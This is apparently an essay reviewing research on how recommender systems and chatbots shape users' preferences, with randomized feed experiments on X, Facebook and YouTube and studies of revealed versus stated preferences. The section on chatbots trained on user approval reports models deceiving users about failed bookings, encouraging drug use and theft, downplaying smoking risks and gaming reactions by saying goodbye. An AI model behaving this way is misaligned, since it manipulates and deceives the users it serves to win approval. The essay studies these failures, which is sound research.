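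Shortening the system's planning horizon helps in some cases. Some kinds of influence take many steps, so a short-sighted system can't learn them. Others reduce reward at first and take too long to make up the loss. A version of this has been proved for a simple case with two possible reward functions, where the change from the first to the second is irreversible. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile for the system.

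But a system with a short horizon also ignores the later damage its influence does. Suppose the two-item feed gains an item C, a clickbait headline that the user has a 60% chance of clicking on. Each showing annoys her and lowers her chance of clicking on anything afterwards by 10 percentage points. A system that maximises the next click shows C every time and gets 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.0 clicks, whereas showing only A would have brought 2.5. A system that looks five sessions ahead, choosing between A and C, shows A until near the end. Lengthening the horizon therefore removes the incentive to use clickbait but creates an incentive to cultivate a taste for B, so no single length guards against both.

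The authors then compare eight rules for deciding which tastes should count:

- Real-time reward scores each moment by the person's tastes at that moment. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly follow this rule, which picks B and converts Bob.
- Final reward lets the person at the end score everything. People often judge better in hindsight, but this gives the system an even freer hand, because no earlier objection counts. Bob's conversion now pays after a single step.
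- Initial reward uses the tastes the person started with, so it picks A. It can also lock people in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the company records his tastes, the best policy keeps him one, and pulls him back if he loses interest.
- Natural-shift reward uses the tastes people would have developed without the system. This allows for ordinary change but gives no credit for helping someone develop beyond it.
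- Constrained real-time reward forbids any departure from that natural course. In most of the authors' examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.
- Myopic reward counts only the next step, which leaves the problem of clickbait.
- Privileged reward treats one set of tastes as correct, so somebody has to decide which.

Scoring a system by a person's original tastes doesn't even guarantee that it won't change those tastes. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises reward as judged by his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is miserable.

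The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, first rules out any policy that scores worse than doing nothing under even one possible θ. From the rest, it picks a policy that can't be improved under one θ without making it worse under another. If doing nothing means leaving the user with a feed of A, then B is ruled out because it scores worse by her original tastes. This rule would keep her from being drawn into online poker, but also from discovering chamber music.

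They conclude that all eight rules either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious, even when the system knows people's preferences perfectly. That conclusion rests on small examples built to make each rule fail, and a rule that fails for Derek might still work for most users of a video app. The researchers are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem. But their examples show that a company can't work out which tastes to serve through better prediction alone, because the answer depends partly on whether preferences the system has changed deserve respect.

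### Users who plan ahead

In these models the user only reacts to recommendations, but real users have theories about how their feeds work and act on them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a naive user, who does whatever is most enjoyable now, with a strategic one, who maximises enjoyment over many sessions by considering how today's clicks will affect tomorrow's recommendations. A strategic listener may skip a guilty pleasure to avoid getting ten more songs like it.

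They tested this on 750 people with a music player they built. They told half the participants to expect personalised recommendations at the end, and gave each participant one of three accounts of how the algorithm learned. People who heard that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who heard that it relied mainly on listening time. Participants who expected recommendations also behaved differently from those who didn't on almost every measure, which suggests that they were trying to get better recommendations, and not just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. In a survey afterwards, nearly half described changing their behaviour on real platforms to influence their recommendations. Some used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

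In the two-item feed, a user who doesn't want to acquire a taste for B can refuse to click on it. If she keeps refusing, B gets no clicks, and even a system that plans ahead does better by showing A. But this protects her only against changes she notices and still opposes. Once she has come to like B, she will use the same control over her clicks to get more of it.

Resistance also has drawbacks, since the listener has to skip songs she likes and the platform records a dislike she doesn't have. Cen and colleagues describe an earlier model by Haupt and colleagues (2023) in which users exaggerate how they differ from other groups so that the system will classify them correctly, a burden that falls particularly on minorities.

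### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Companies can train chatbots on users' reactions, much as they train recommenders on clicks. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) warned that a language model trained on human feedback probably has an incentive to win approval by any available means, including manipulation.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly retraining a safety-trained chatbot on positive and negative ratings from simulated users, which were themselves language models. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and telling others that a failed booking had gone through. When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise them from descriptions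 of their character and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity barely detected the change.

Safeguards only partly helped. When the team filtered the booking data to remove conversations that another model judged harmful, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of making them.

Most of this is flattery or deception of people whose wishes stay the same. The closest match to an influence incentive is a scenario in which users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Simulated users who try it enjoy it and give higher ratings later in the conversation, and the chatbot learned to play down the risks so that more of them would try it. The authors call this set-up unrealistic. They also trained over as many as ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, which they attribute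 to unstable training.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from a live product, Meta's chatbot. The researchers, working at Meta, trained versions of the chatbot to earn the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They chose this signal partly because users who gave more of these reactions were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on predicted hearts raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Average helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one.

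The version with the larger weight also began saying goodbye too often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tend to give one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye at every turn. So a deployed system did learn to exploit its users' feedback, in a way that had little to do with serving them better. The test did not measure whether users' preferences changed, and a chatbot that keeps ending conversations is unlikely to make users dependent on it.

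Evidence from real users is more worrying. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), whose team included researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. It looked for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than average.

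This evidence is observational, so it doesn't show that training on approval caused the risky replies. It does suggest that a system trained on those ratings alone would be rewarded more for some replies that leave people worse off. The authors acknowledge that the ratings may also reflect a real wish to hand decisions over. But a thumbs-up records what someone thinks at the time. Some users who had sent messages that Claude drafted for them came back with regrets and said things like "it wasn't me".

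## How much do feeds change what people think and do?

The analysis of Claude's conversations could not separate the chatbot's effects on people from tendencies they already had. Research on feeds has the same problem, because someone who watches hours of partisan video may have been just as partisan beforehand. The best evidence therefore comes from randomised experiments, which work like A/B tests.

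### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between two tabs. "For you" showed posts that an algorithm had selected and ordered, many of them from accounts the user didn't follow. "Following" showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used the two tabs to run an experiment without the company's involvement. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, asked which tab they normally used, and randomly assigned each person to one of the two. They paid participants to keep to their assigned tab for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

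This gave the team two experiments in one. About 76% of participants normally used the algorithmic feed, so for them the choice was between keeping the algorithm and switching it off. The other 24% either stayed with the chronological feed or switched the algorithm on. The effects of each switch, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
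| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that matter to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every effect in the first column is statistically significant, and none in the second is. The Republican issues, which included inflation, immigration and crime, made up 42.5% of the priorities of people who switched the algorithm on, compared with 37.8% for those who stayed with the chronological feed.

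These effects are modest and imprecisely estimated. The 95% confidence interval for the 4.7-point effect runs from 0.7 to 8.7, so the true figure could be close to zero or almost twice as large. When the team combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to a position more conservative than about 55% of it. Switching the algorithm off moved people by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. This difference isn't due to a shortage of participants, because three times as many people took part in the switching-off comparison.

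The algorithm shifted opinions on current issues, but neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The shift in opinions seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

To see how the algorithm changed the feeds, the team asked some participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each tab. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts barely differed. The feeds differed much more in who wrote the posts. News organisations accounted for 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while political activists accounted for 21.5% and 27.3% respectively.

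The experiment can't show whether anyone at X intended this. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes political posts that get a lot of engagement, and that in this setting those posts happened to be more conservative. If so, the same algorithm could push people in a different direction in another country.

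### Why switching it off did nothing

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the one-way effect to the accounts users followed while the algorithm was on. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear after a switch back to the chronological feed, because it shows posts from everyone a user follows. Similarly, if the woman who watched boat videos had subscribed to the restorer's channel, she would still see his videos after switching off recommendations.

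The team checked this by working out what participants would have seen in the chronological tab at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed, a relative increase of 60%. There was no such gap before the experiment. Participants who had used the algorithm all along would already have followed the accounts it led them to, and they kept following them when it was off.

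The asymmetry could also arise because people who had chosen the chronological tab differed from other users. They were slightly older, and they were more likely to have been to college and to use X for serious news. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for these differences, but the researchers had no measure of traits such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of tab and the response to new content. The evidence about followed accounts makes the researchers' explanation plausible but does not rule out this alternative.

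### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the X experiment, the best-known test of a feed algorithm had found no political effect. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US presidential election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). There were around 40,000 volunteers, according to a news report (*Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds*, 2023). The researchers worked with Meta, which could not block the results.

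Switching from the ranked feed to a chronological one had large effects on what people saw and did. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, or about a fifth less than the ranked-feed group. The chronological feed contained 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feed, but 43% less uncivil content. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, political knowledge, how far apart people were on the issues, or other key attitudes.

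Other experiments in the same project produced similar results. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feeds of some of their 23,377 participants. Such posts made up 36.2% of what those people saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group, but none of the eight political attitudes measured changed detectably. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that a reduction of about 70% in exposure to sources that repeatedly publish misinformation also had no measurable effect.

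Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, later pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed while the chronological-feed experiment was running, to limit false claims of voter fraud. The control group therefore did not have Facebook's ordinary algorithm throughout. In a separate dataset, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% over an overlapping period, so at least part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage in filtering out such sources may have been temporary. They suggest that some of the experiment's other results might not hold under normal ranking either.

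### How both results can be right

The results from X and Meta conflict less than they seem to. In the Meta experiment, Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they did that on X. Affective polarisation stayed the same in both experiments. The new finding from X came from switching the algorithm on, which the Meta experiment did not test.

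The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. It made up 13.5% of participants' Facebook feeds, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics, but about half of the posts that the X team recorded. When a feed is mostly family photographs and hobby groups, reordering it gives political posts less chance to influence anyone.

If the explanation based on followed accounts is right, leaving a platform should have more effect than switching to a chronological feed, because it also removes the accounts people have come to follow. There is weak support for this. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes an experiment in which some of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the election. Deactivating Facebook reduced Trump's self-reported net vote among participants, but Gauthier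 and colleagues note that the effect fell short of the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

None of this shows that Facebook's algorithm once changed people's politics. Switching it off would have no effect whether it had already influenced people or had never influenced them at all. To find out which is true, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for people who had been using Facebook without it.

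### Removing only the hostile posts

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel each other out. On Facebook, the switch showed users more political content but less uncivil content. A narrower experiment can show whether one kind of post affects what people think or do.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that reordered the algorithmic feed on X before the user saw it. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants saw. After three days without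 changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra ones to others' feeds for a week. The control groups kept their normal feeds.

During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 people completed the experiment. They rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate each shift with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But both confidence intervals nearly reach zero. The follow-up survey also came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. In surveys within the feed, reported anger and sadness also moved by 4 or 5 points out of 100, but the follow-up survey detected no effects on emotions.

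About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. This makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also means few of them could have deliberately resisted the influence.

The team found no significant effect on engagement, but this is only weak evidence that platforms could reduce hostility without losing engagement. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in their control group, and the sample was too small to tell whether even a difference that large was due to chance.

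Piccardi's team cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in one group. Switching between X's two tabs changed the whole mixture of posts and probably altered the number of hostile ones much less, which may explain why this experiment affected polarisation and the tab comparison didn't. So feeds can make people feel colder towards their opponents, but X's ranking in 2023 didn't detectably do so compared with a chronological feed.

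### YouTube and the rabbit hole

Critics have long accused YouTube of gradually leading viewers from ordinary videos to extreme ones. Testing this requires knowing what the same person would have watched without the recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) approached this problem with automated accounts (bots). Some bots copied the viewing of real users, while others followed YouTube's recommendations according to fixed rules. The difference between the two groups' viewing showed what the users' own choices had added.

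Bots that relied on YouTube's recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than real users, according to *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, a University of Pennsylvania summary of the research. If the recommendations were pulling people towards partisan videos, the bots' viewing should have been more partisan. In another test, bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos. The recommendations beside the video lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos, whatever the bot had watched before, while those on the home page changed more gradually. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences.

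This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations don't generally push viewers towards extremes. But a bot has no opinions to change, so the method measures what YouTube offers, not how it affects people. The method also treats the real user's choices as independent of the algorithm. The X experiment gives reason to doubt this, because people in it chose to follow activists the algorithm had shown them. Similarly, a YouTube viewer who now searches for a partisan channel by name may have first found it through a recommendation.

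### Does targeted advertising control people?

People who claim that platforms can control individuals often point to targeted advertising. They argue that a campaign with enough data about a voter can work out which message will change that voter's mind. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta removed all political ads from some users' feeds. For another group on Facebook, it removed only the political ads aimed at people on lists supplied by the advertiser, at visitors to the advertiser's website, or at users whom Facebook judged to be similar to them.

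The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political advertisements a week, and 62% of these were targeted in one of those ways. Removing the targeted advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, donations, polarisation, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates. For several of these outcomes, Allcott and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations. People who saw no targeted advertisements voted for Trump slightly more often, but this difference was no longer significant after the team adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. It also did not appear when they removed all political advertisements.

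The targeting and purpose of the advertisements help explain the lack of effect. Campaigns mostly targeted their own supporters, and 46% of the presidential advertisements were fundraising appeals, while only 26% were meant to persuade. The experiment shows that this advertising did little in practice, but it is a weaker test of what a campaign could do by concentrating on undecided voters, or by advertising earlier in a less familiar contest.

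Small effects on individuals can still be worth paying for. The experiment's best estimate was that campaigns gained about one net vote for every 2,850 advertisements shown, although the true figure could be zero. At the top of the confidence interval, $1,000 of advertising would have brought 30 net votes, compared with about six in an earlier estimate for television. A campaign could reasonably buy advertisements on those terms without being able to name one person whose vote they had changed. If the advertising is manipulative at all, it fits Benn and Lazar's idea of stochastic manipulation rather than the picture of a company steering a chosen individual.

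### What trials of a few weeks can't show

A finding of no effect in these studies means that any effect was too small to detect in the time available. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects on affective polarisation larger than 0.12 standard deviations. According to an estimate cited by Allcott and colleagues, affective polarisation in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. If the two scales are comparable, the experiment could have missed an effect equal to more than five years of that growth.

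Effects could build up over years of use, but they could also wear off. The X experiment surveyed people while they were still using their assigned feeds, and nobody has reported whether their opinions drifted back afterwards. Changes in taste are even harder to judge from these trials, because their questions were about politics, not what people enjoyed watching or reading. The trials also didn't test whether a system's training had rewarded it for shifting opinions, so they provide no evidence of an influence incentive.

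Experiments that randomly assign individuals to feeds also miss effects that depend on everyone using the same kind of feed. Someone with a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have learned what the algorithm rewards. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* calls these "general equilibrium" effects and notes that the Meta experiment could not measure them. The two groups can also affect each other, as they can in companies' own A/B tests. Iyer notes that participants with chronological feeds saw posts from friends whose feeds were still ranked, which could shrink any difference between the groups.

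D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, show how one group of users can alter what another reads. They built a small news site that ranked articles by popularity and updated the ranking after each visitor. The points an article gained from a click depended on two settings:

points for the reader's own political group = 1, or 1 + η if the reader also highlighted the article

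points for the other groups = (1 − λ) × the same amount

Here η (eta) is the bonus for active engagement and λ (lambda) is the degree of personalisation. If both are zero, each click adds one point for everyone. If η is 100 and λ is 1, a highlighted article gains 101 points among readers on the same side as the person who highlighted it and none among the rest. The model assumes that people with extreme views highlight articles more often, as earlier research found. Their favourites therefore rise in the ranking, where moderate readers on the same side see and click on them.

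The team tested this with hundreds of participants, comparing a ranking that strongly weighted both engagement and personalisation with one that used neither. Under the first ranking, people clicked on more extreme articles, and there was less overlap between what the left and right read. The experiment measured clicks on a purpose-built site, so it gives no direct evidence about opinions. But it demonstrates an effect that a trial of separate individuals would largely miss, because changing the ranking for one moderate reader would not change the votes that more extreme readers had already cast.

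The chronological feed is also a poor stand-in for life without ranking algorithms. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, so many participants in the X experiment who preferred chronological order had probably used ranking before, and may have found some of the accounts they followed through it. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* notes that people on Facebook have joined groups and followed pages on the assumption that ranking would hide most of the posts. Showing them everything chronologically produces a feed that nobody would have deliberately put together. These experiments therefore compare different amounts of exposure to ranking among people whose habits ranking has already shaped.

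An experiment on new users would be a better test. As the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán told Science Media Centre Spain, the X experiment does not show how the algorithm would affect someone new to the platform. A company could randomly give new users a ranked or an unranked feed before they follow anyone, and compare the two groups several years later. Ideally, it would assign whole towns or circles of friends to the same feed.

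## Do people want what they are shown?

A ranked feed can fill users' evenings with things they would rather not have watched, even if it doesn't change their opinions. Companies usually infer what users want from what they do. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences, and call what people say they want when asked stated preferences. If the woman who came for help with her tap watched boat videos for an hour, then on the companies' view she wanted boat videos, whatever she says the next morning.

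There is a good case for trusting behaviour as evidence of what people want. A user who watches a video gives up time she could have spent on something else, but she gives up nothing by saying in a survey that she prefers documentaries. Behavioural records also cover every user, while few people fill in surveys. Anyone who overrules a user's clicks needs some other account of what is good for her, and may end up substituting their own taste.

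In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen criticised the inference from what people choose to what makes them better off. One act can have many motives, and some have nothing to do with the person's own good. Suppose two people give the same sum to a campaign against torture. One is losing sleep over the victims and gets some relief from giving, a motive Sen called sympathy. The other isn't distressed but gives because she believes torture is wrong, which Sen called commitment. The donations look identical, but only the first donor feels better off for giving. Similarly, a user may open a politician's post because she agrees with it, because it infuriates her or because her job requires it.

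A defender can reply that thousands of clicks resolve the ambiguity of a single click. Someone who reads about politics only for work will probably stop at weekends, and the log will record the change. But if a user has two motives that conflict every time she picks up her phone, more clicks of the same kind may not help distinguish them.

### A user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a company that wants only to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host cannot tell whether the guest loves crisps or is hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

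In their model, the user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing what the impulsive self is like.

Four quantities describe a session of videos:

- v is the average value of a video to the reflective self while she is still interested.
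- W is the value of what she would otherwise do with the time.
- q is the chance, after each video, that her reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that a video hooks her impulsive self, which the authors call "moreishness".

Her reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and gains v − W from each. Her impulsive self then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) videos on average. She gets nothing from these and loses W each time. So the expected totals are:

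videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose that W is 1, v is 1.5, q is 0.8 and p is 0. She watches five videos on average and comes out 2.5 ahead. The company then tries three different changes to the feed:

| Feed | Videos watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds her interest longer (q = 5/6) | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish (p = 0.5) | 6 | 1.5 |
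| More moreish, with better videos (p = 0.5, v = 1.9) | 6 | 3.5 |

All three changes lengthen the average session from five videos to six. Two of them make her better off and one makes her worse off, but a company that looks only at session length can't tell which. The last row also shows that moreishness isn't always bad, because videos that are hard to stop watching may also be worth more.

If the company keeps raising p and changes nothing else, she watches more and more until p reaches about 0.71, when she watches 7.5 videos per session and gains nothing from them. If p rises any further, her reflective self stops opening the app. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero, much as some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

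Other data can help. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so longer sessions combined with fewer visits are a warning sign. Bing's managers used similar reasoning when they chose to count how many tasks people brought to the site. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest offering breaks, because someone who leaves as soon as the app suggests a pause was probably no longer enjoying it. But each method relies on an assumption about which behaviour comes from the reflective self. If a notification can get someone to open an app with little thought, visits are a less reliable sign of what people want than the model implies.

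### Asking people about their feeds

The model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with its ranked feed than with a chronological one, so by revealed preference the ranked feed was better. Smitha Milli and colleagues checked this against users' stated preferences in their audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

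In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the first ten from their chronological feed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

Participants rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. They rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. The ranked political tweets were also angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations.

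On the whole, the ranked feed did not show people things they disliked. But its overall advantage was small for a system that makes predictions about every user and every tweet, and the chronological feed did better on politics. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and the study covered only the top of each feed at one moment.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied news feeds in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. They gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but in the mock feed they had engaged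 with both about equally. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy theory post on a real platform and then being shown a large number of them.

This study illustrates the gap better than it measures it. The final sample had only 20 people, and the researchers had excluded four others because they showed no gap. The researchers probably also widened the gap by telling participants to react instinctively to the first set of posts and to think about an ideal feed for the second.

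### Paying for a time limit

If people give up money to restrain themselves, that is stronger evidence of what they want than telling a survey that they want better news. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested this in 2020 on about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Some participants could use the app to set daily time limits, which took effect the next day. In most versions, they couldn't immediately override a limit they had reached. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained them and kept using them to the end. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

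The researchers also offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. That group used the apps 56 minutes less per day while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that use is partly a habit, so that an extra hour today makes people want more tomorrow.

Allcott and his co-authors combined the two results in a model. It predicts that without self-control problems, people would eventually use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a fall of 31%, partly because using them less would weaken the habit. The 22 minutes is a direct measurement, but the 48 depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how habits fade. The apps included web browsers, so not all of this use was social media.

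Participants varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary of the research, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% had said at the start that they didn't want to change how much they used their phones. The sample wasn't representative of American adults, though weighting it to match the population made the estimated effect larger. The surveys also guided people through setting limits, which fewer would probably have done unprompted.

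These results are a problem for the defence because setting a limit is also a choice. Someone who sets a 30-minute limit on Monday and tries to watch for an hour on Tuesday has revealed two preferences. The theory doesn't specify which one the company should serve, but a system trained on viewing time records only the second.

But people may overuse the apps and still be better off with them. The woman may wish she had stopped after 40 minutes and still be glad of those 40 minutes. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each person about $4.62 over three weeks, which is small compared with the value people place on access to social media.

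### Staying because everyone else does

Even a user with perfect self-control may use an app she wishes didn't exist. If all her friends make their plans on it, leaving means missing those plans. Her use shows that she prefers being on the app to being the only one off it, but she might still prefer that nobody used it.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured these preferences in money. In 2023 they asked American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told students that a computer would draw a random payment, and that anyone chosen to take part would be offered it only if it was at least the amount they had named.

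The students valued three situations. In the first, they would leave while everyone else stayed. In the second, the researchers would also have asked the other participating students at their university to leave, in return for payment. In the third, all the participating students would leave together. The average values were as follows:

| Situation | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
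| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving after others have had the same offer | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

When the alternative was a campus without the platform, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on it. For the average TikTok user, using the app was $24 worse than a campus without it, and quitting alone was $55 worse than using it. Being off TikTok while everyone else stayed on was therefore $79 worse than a campus without it. That loss would keep people on the app even if they got little from the videos.

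As a check, the team ran the same experiment on navigation apps, and students didn't want to lose those even if everyone else lost them too. This makes it less likely that the results come from the wording of the questions or a general dislike of technology companies.

The exact figures are open to doubt. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The researchers promised a mass deactivation only if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university, but the company that supplied their participants had signed up an average of 7%. Students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of a deactivation at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely tended to value the platform even less.

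Sen's point applies here too. A student might pay to remove TikTok from campus because she fears missing out, or because she thinks it is bad for other people. Only the first motive is evidence that the app makes her own life worse. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished did not exist, with 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users naming it as their main reason.

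Trials that study people individually can miss this harm, along with other effects that depend on what everyone does. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that these trials typically ask one person to quit social media while her friends keep using it. If she feels no better afterwards, being left out may have offset the benefits of quitting.

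None of this is evidence against ranking in particular. A chronological Instagram could trap people in the same way, since they stay because their friends are there.

### Why stated preferences aren't the answer either

If platforms asked people what they want, the answers would depend on the question. When Bursztyn's team asked TikTok users directly, 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok, but 60% gave it a negative value in the pricing exercise. For Instagram, the direct question produced the higher figure, 57% against 46%. If the two methods were measuring a single fixed preference, they should have agreed more closely.

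People also tend to give respectable answers. Few will tell a researcher that they want more celebrity gossip, even if they enjoy it. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in their interviews by asking participants to design a feed for a fictional person. The resulting feeds favoured reliable sources and were less similar to a feed ranked by engagement than a random ordering was. But people choosing for someone else may pick what they think that person ought to read rather than what that person would enjoy.

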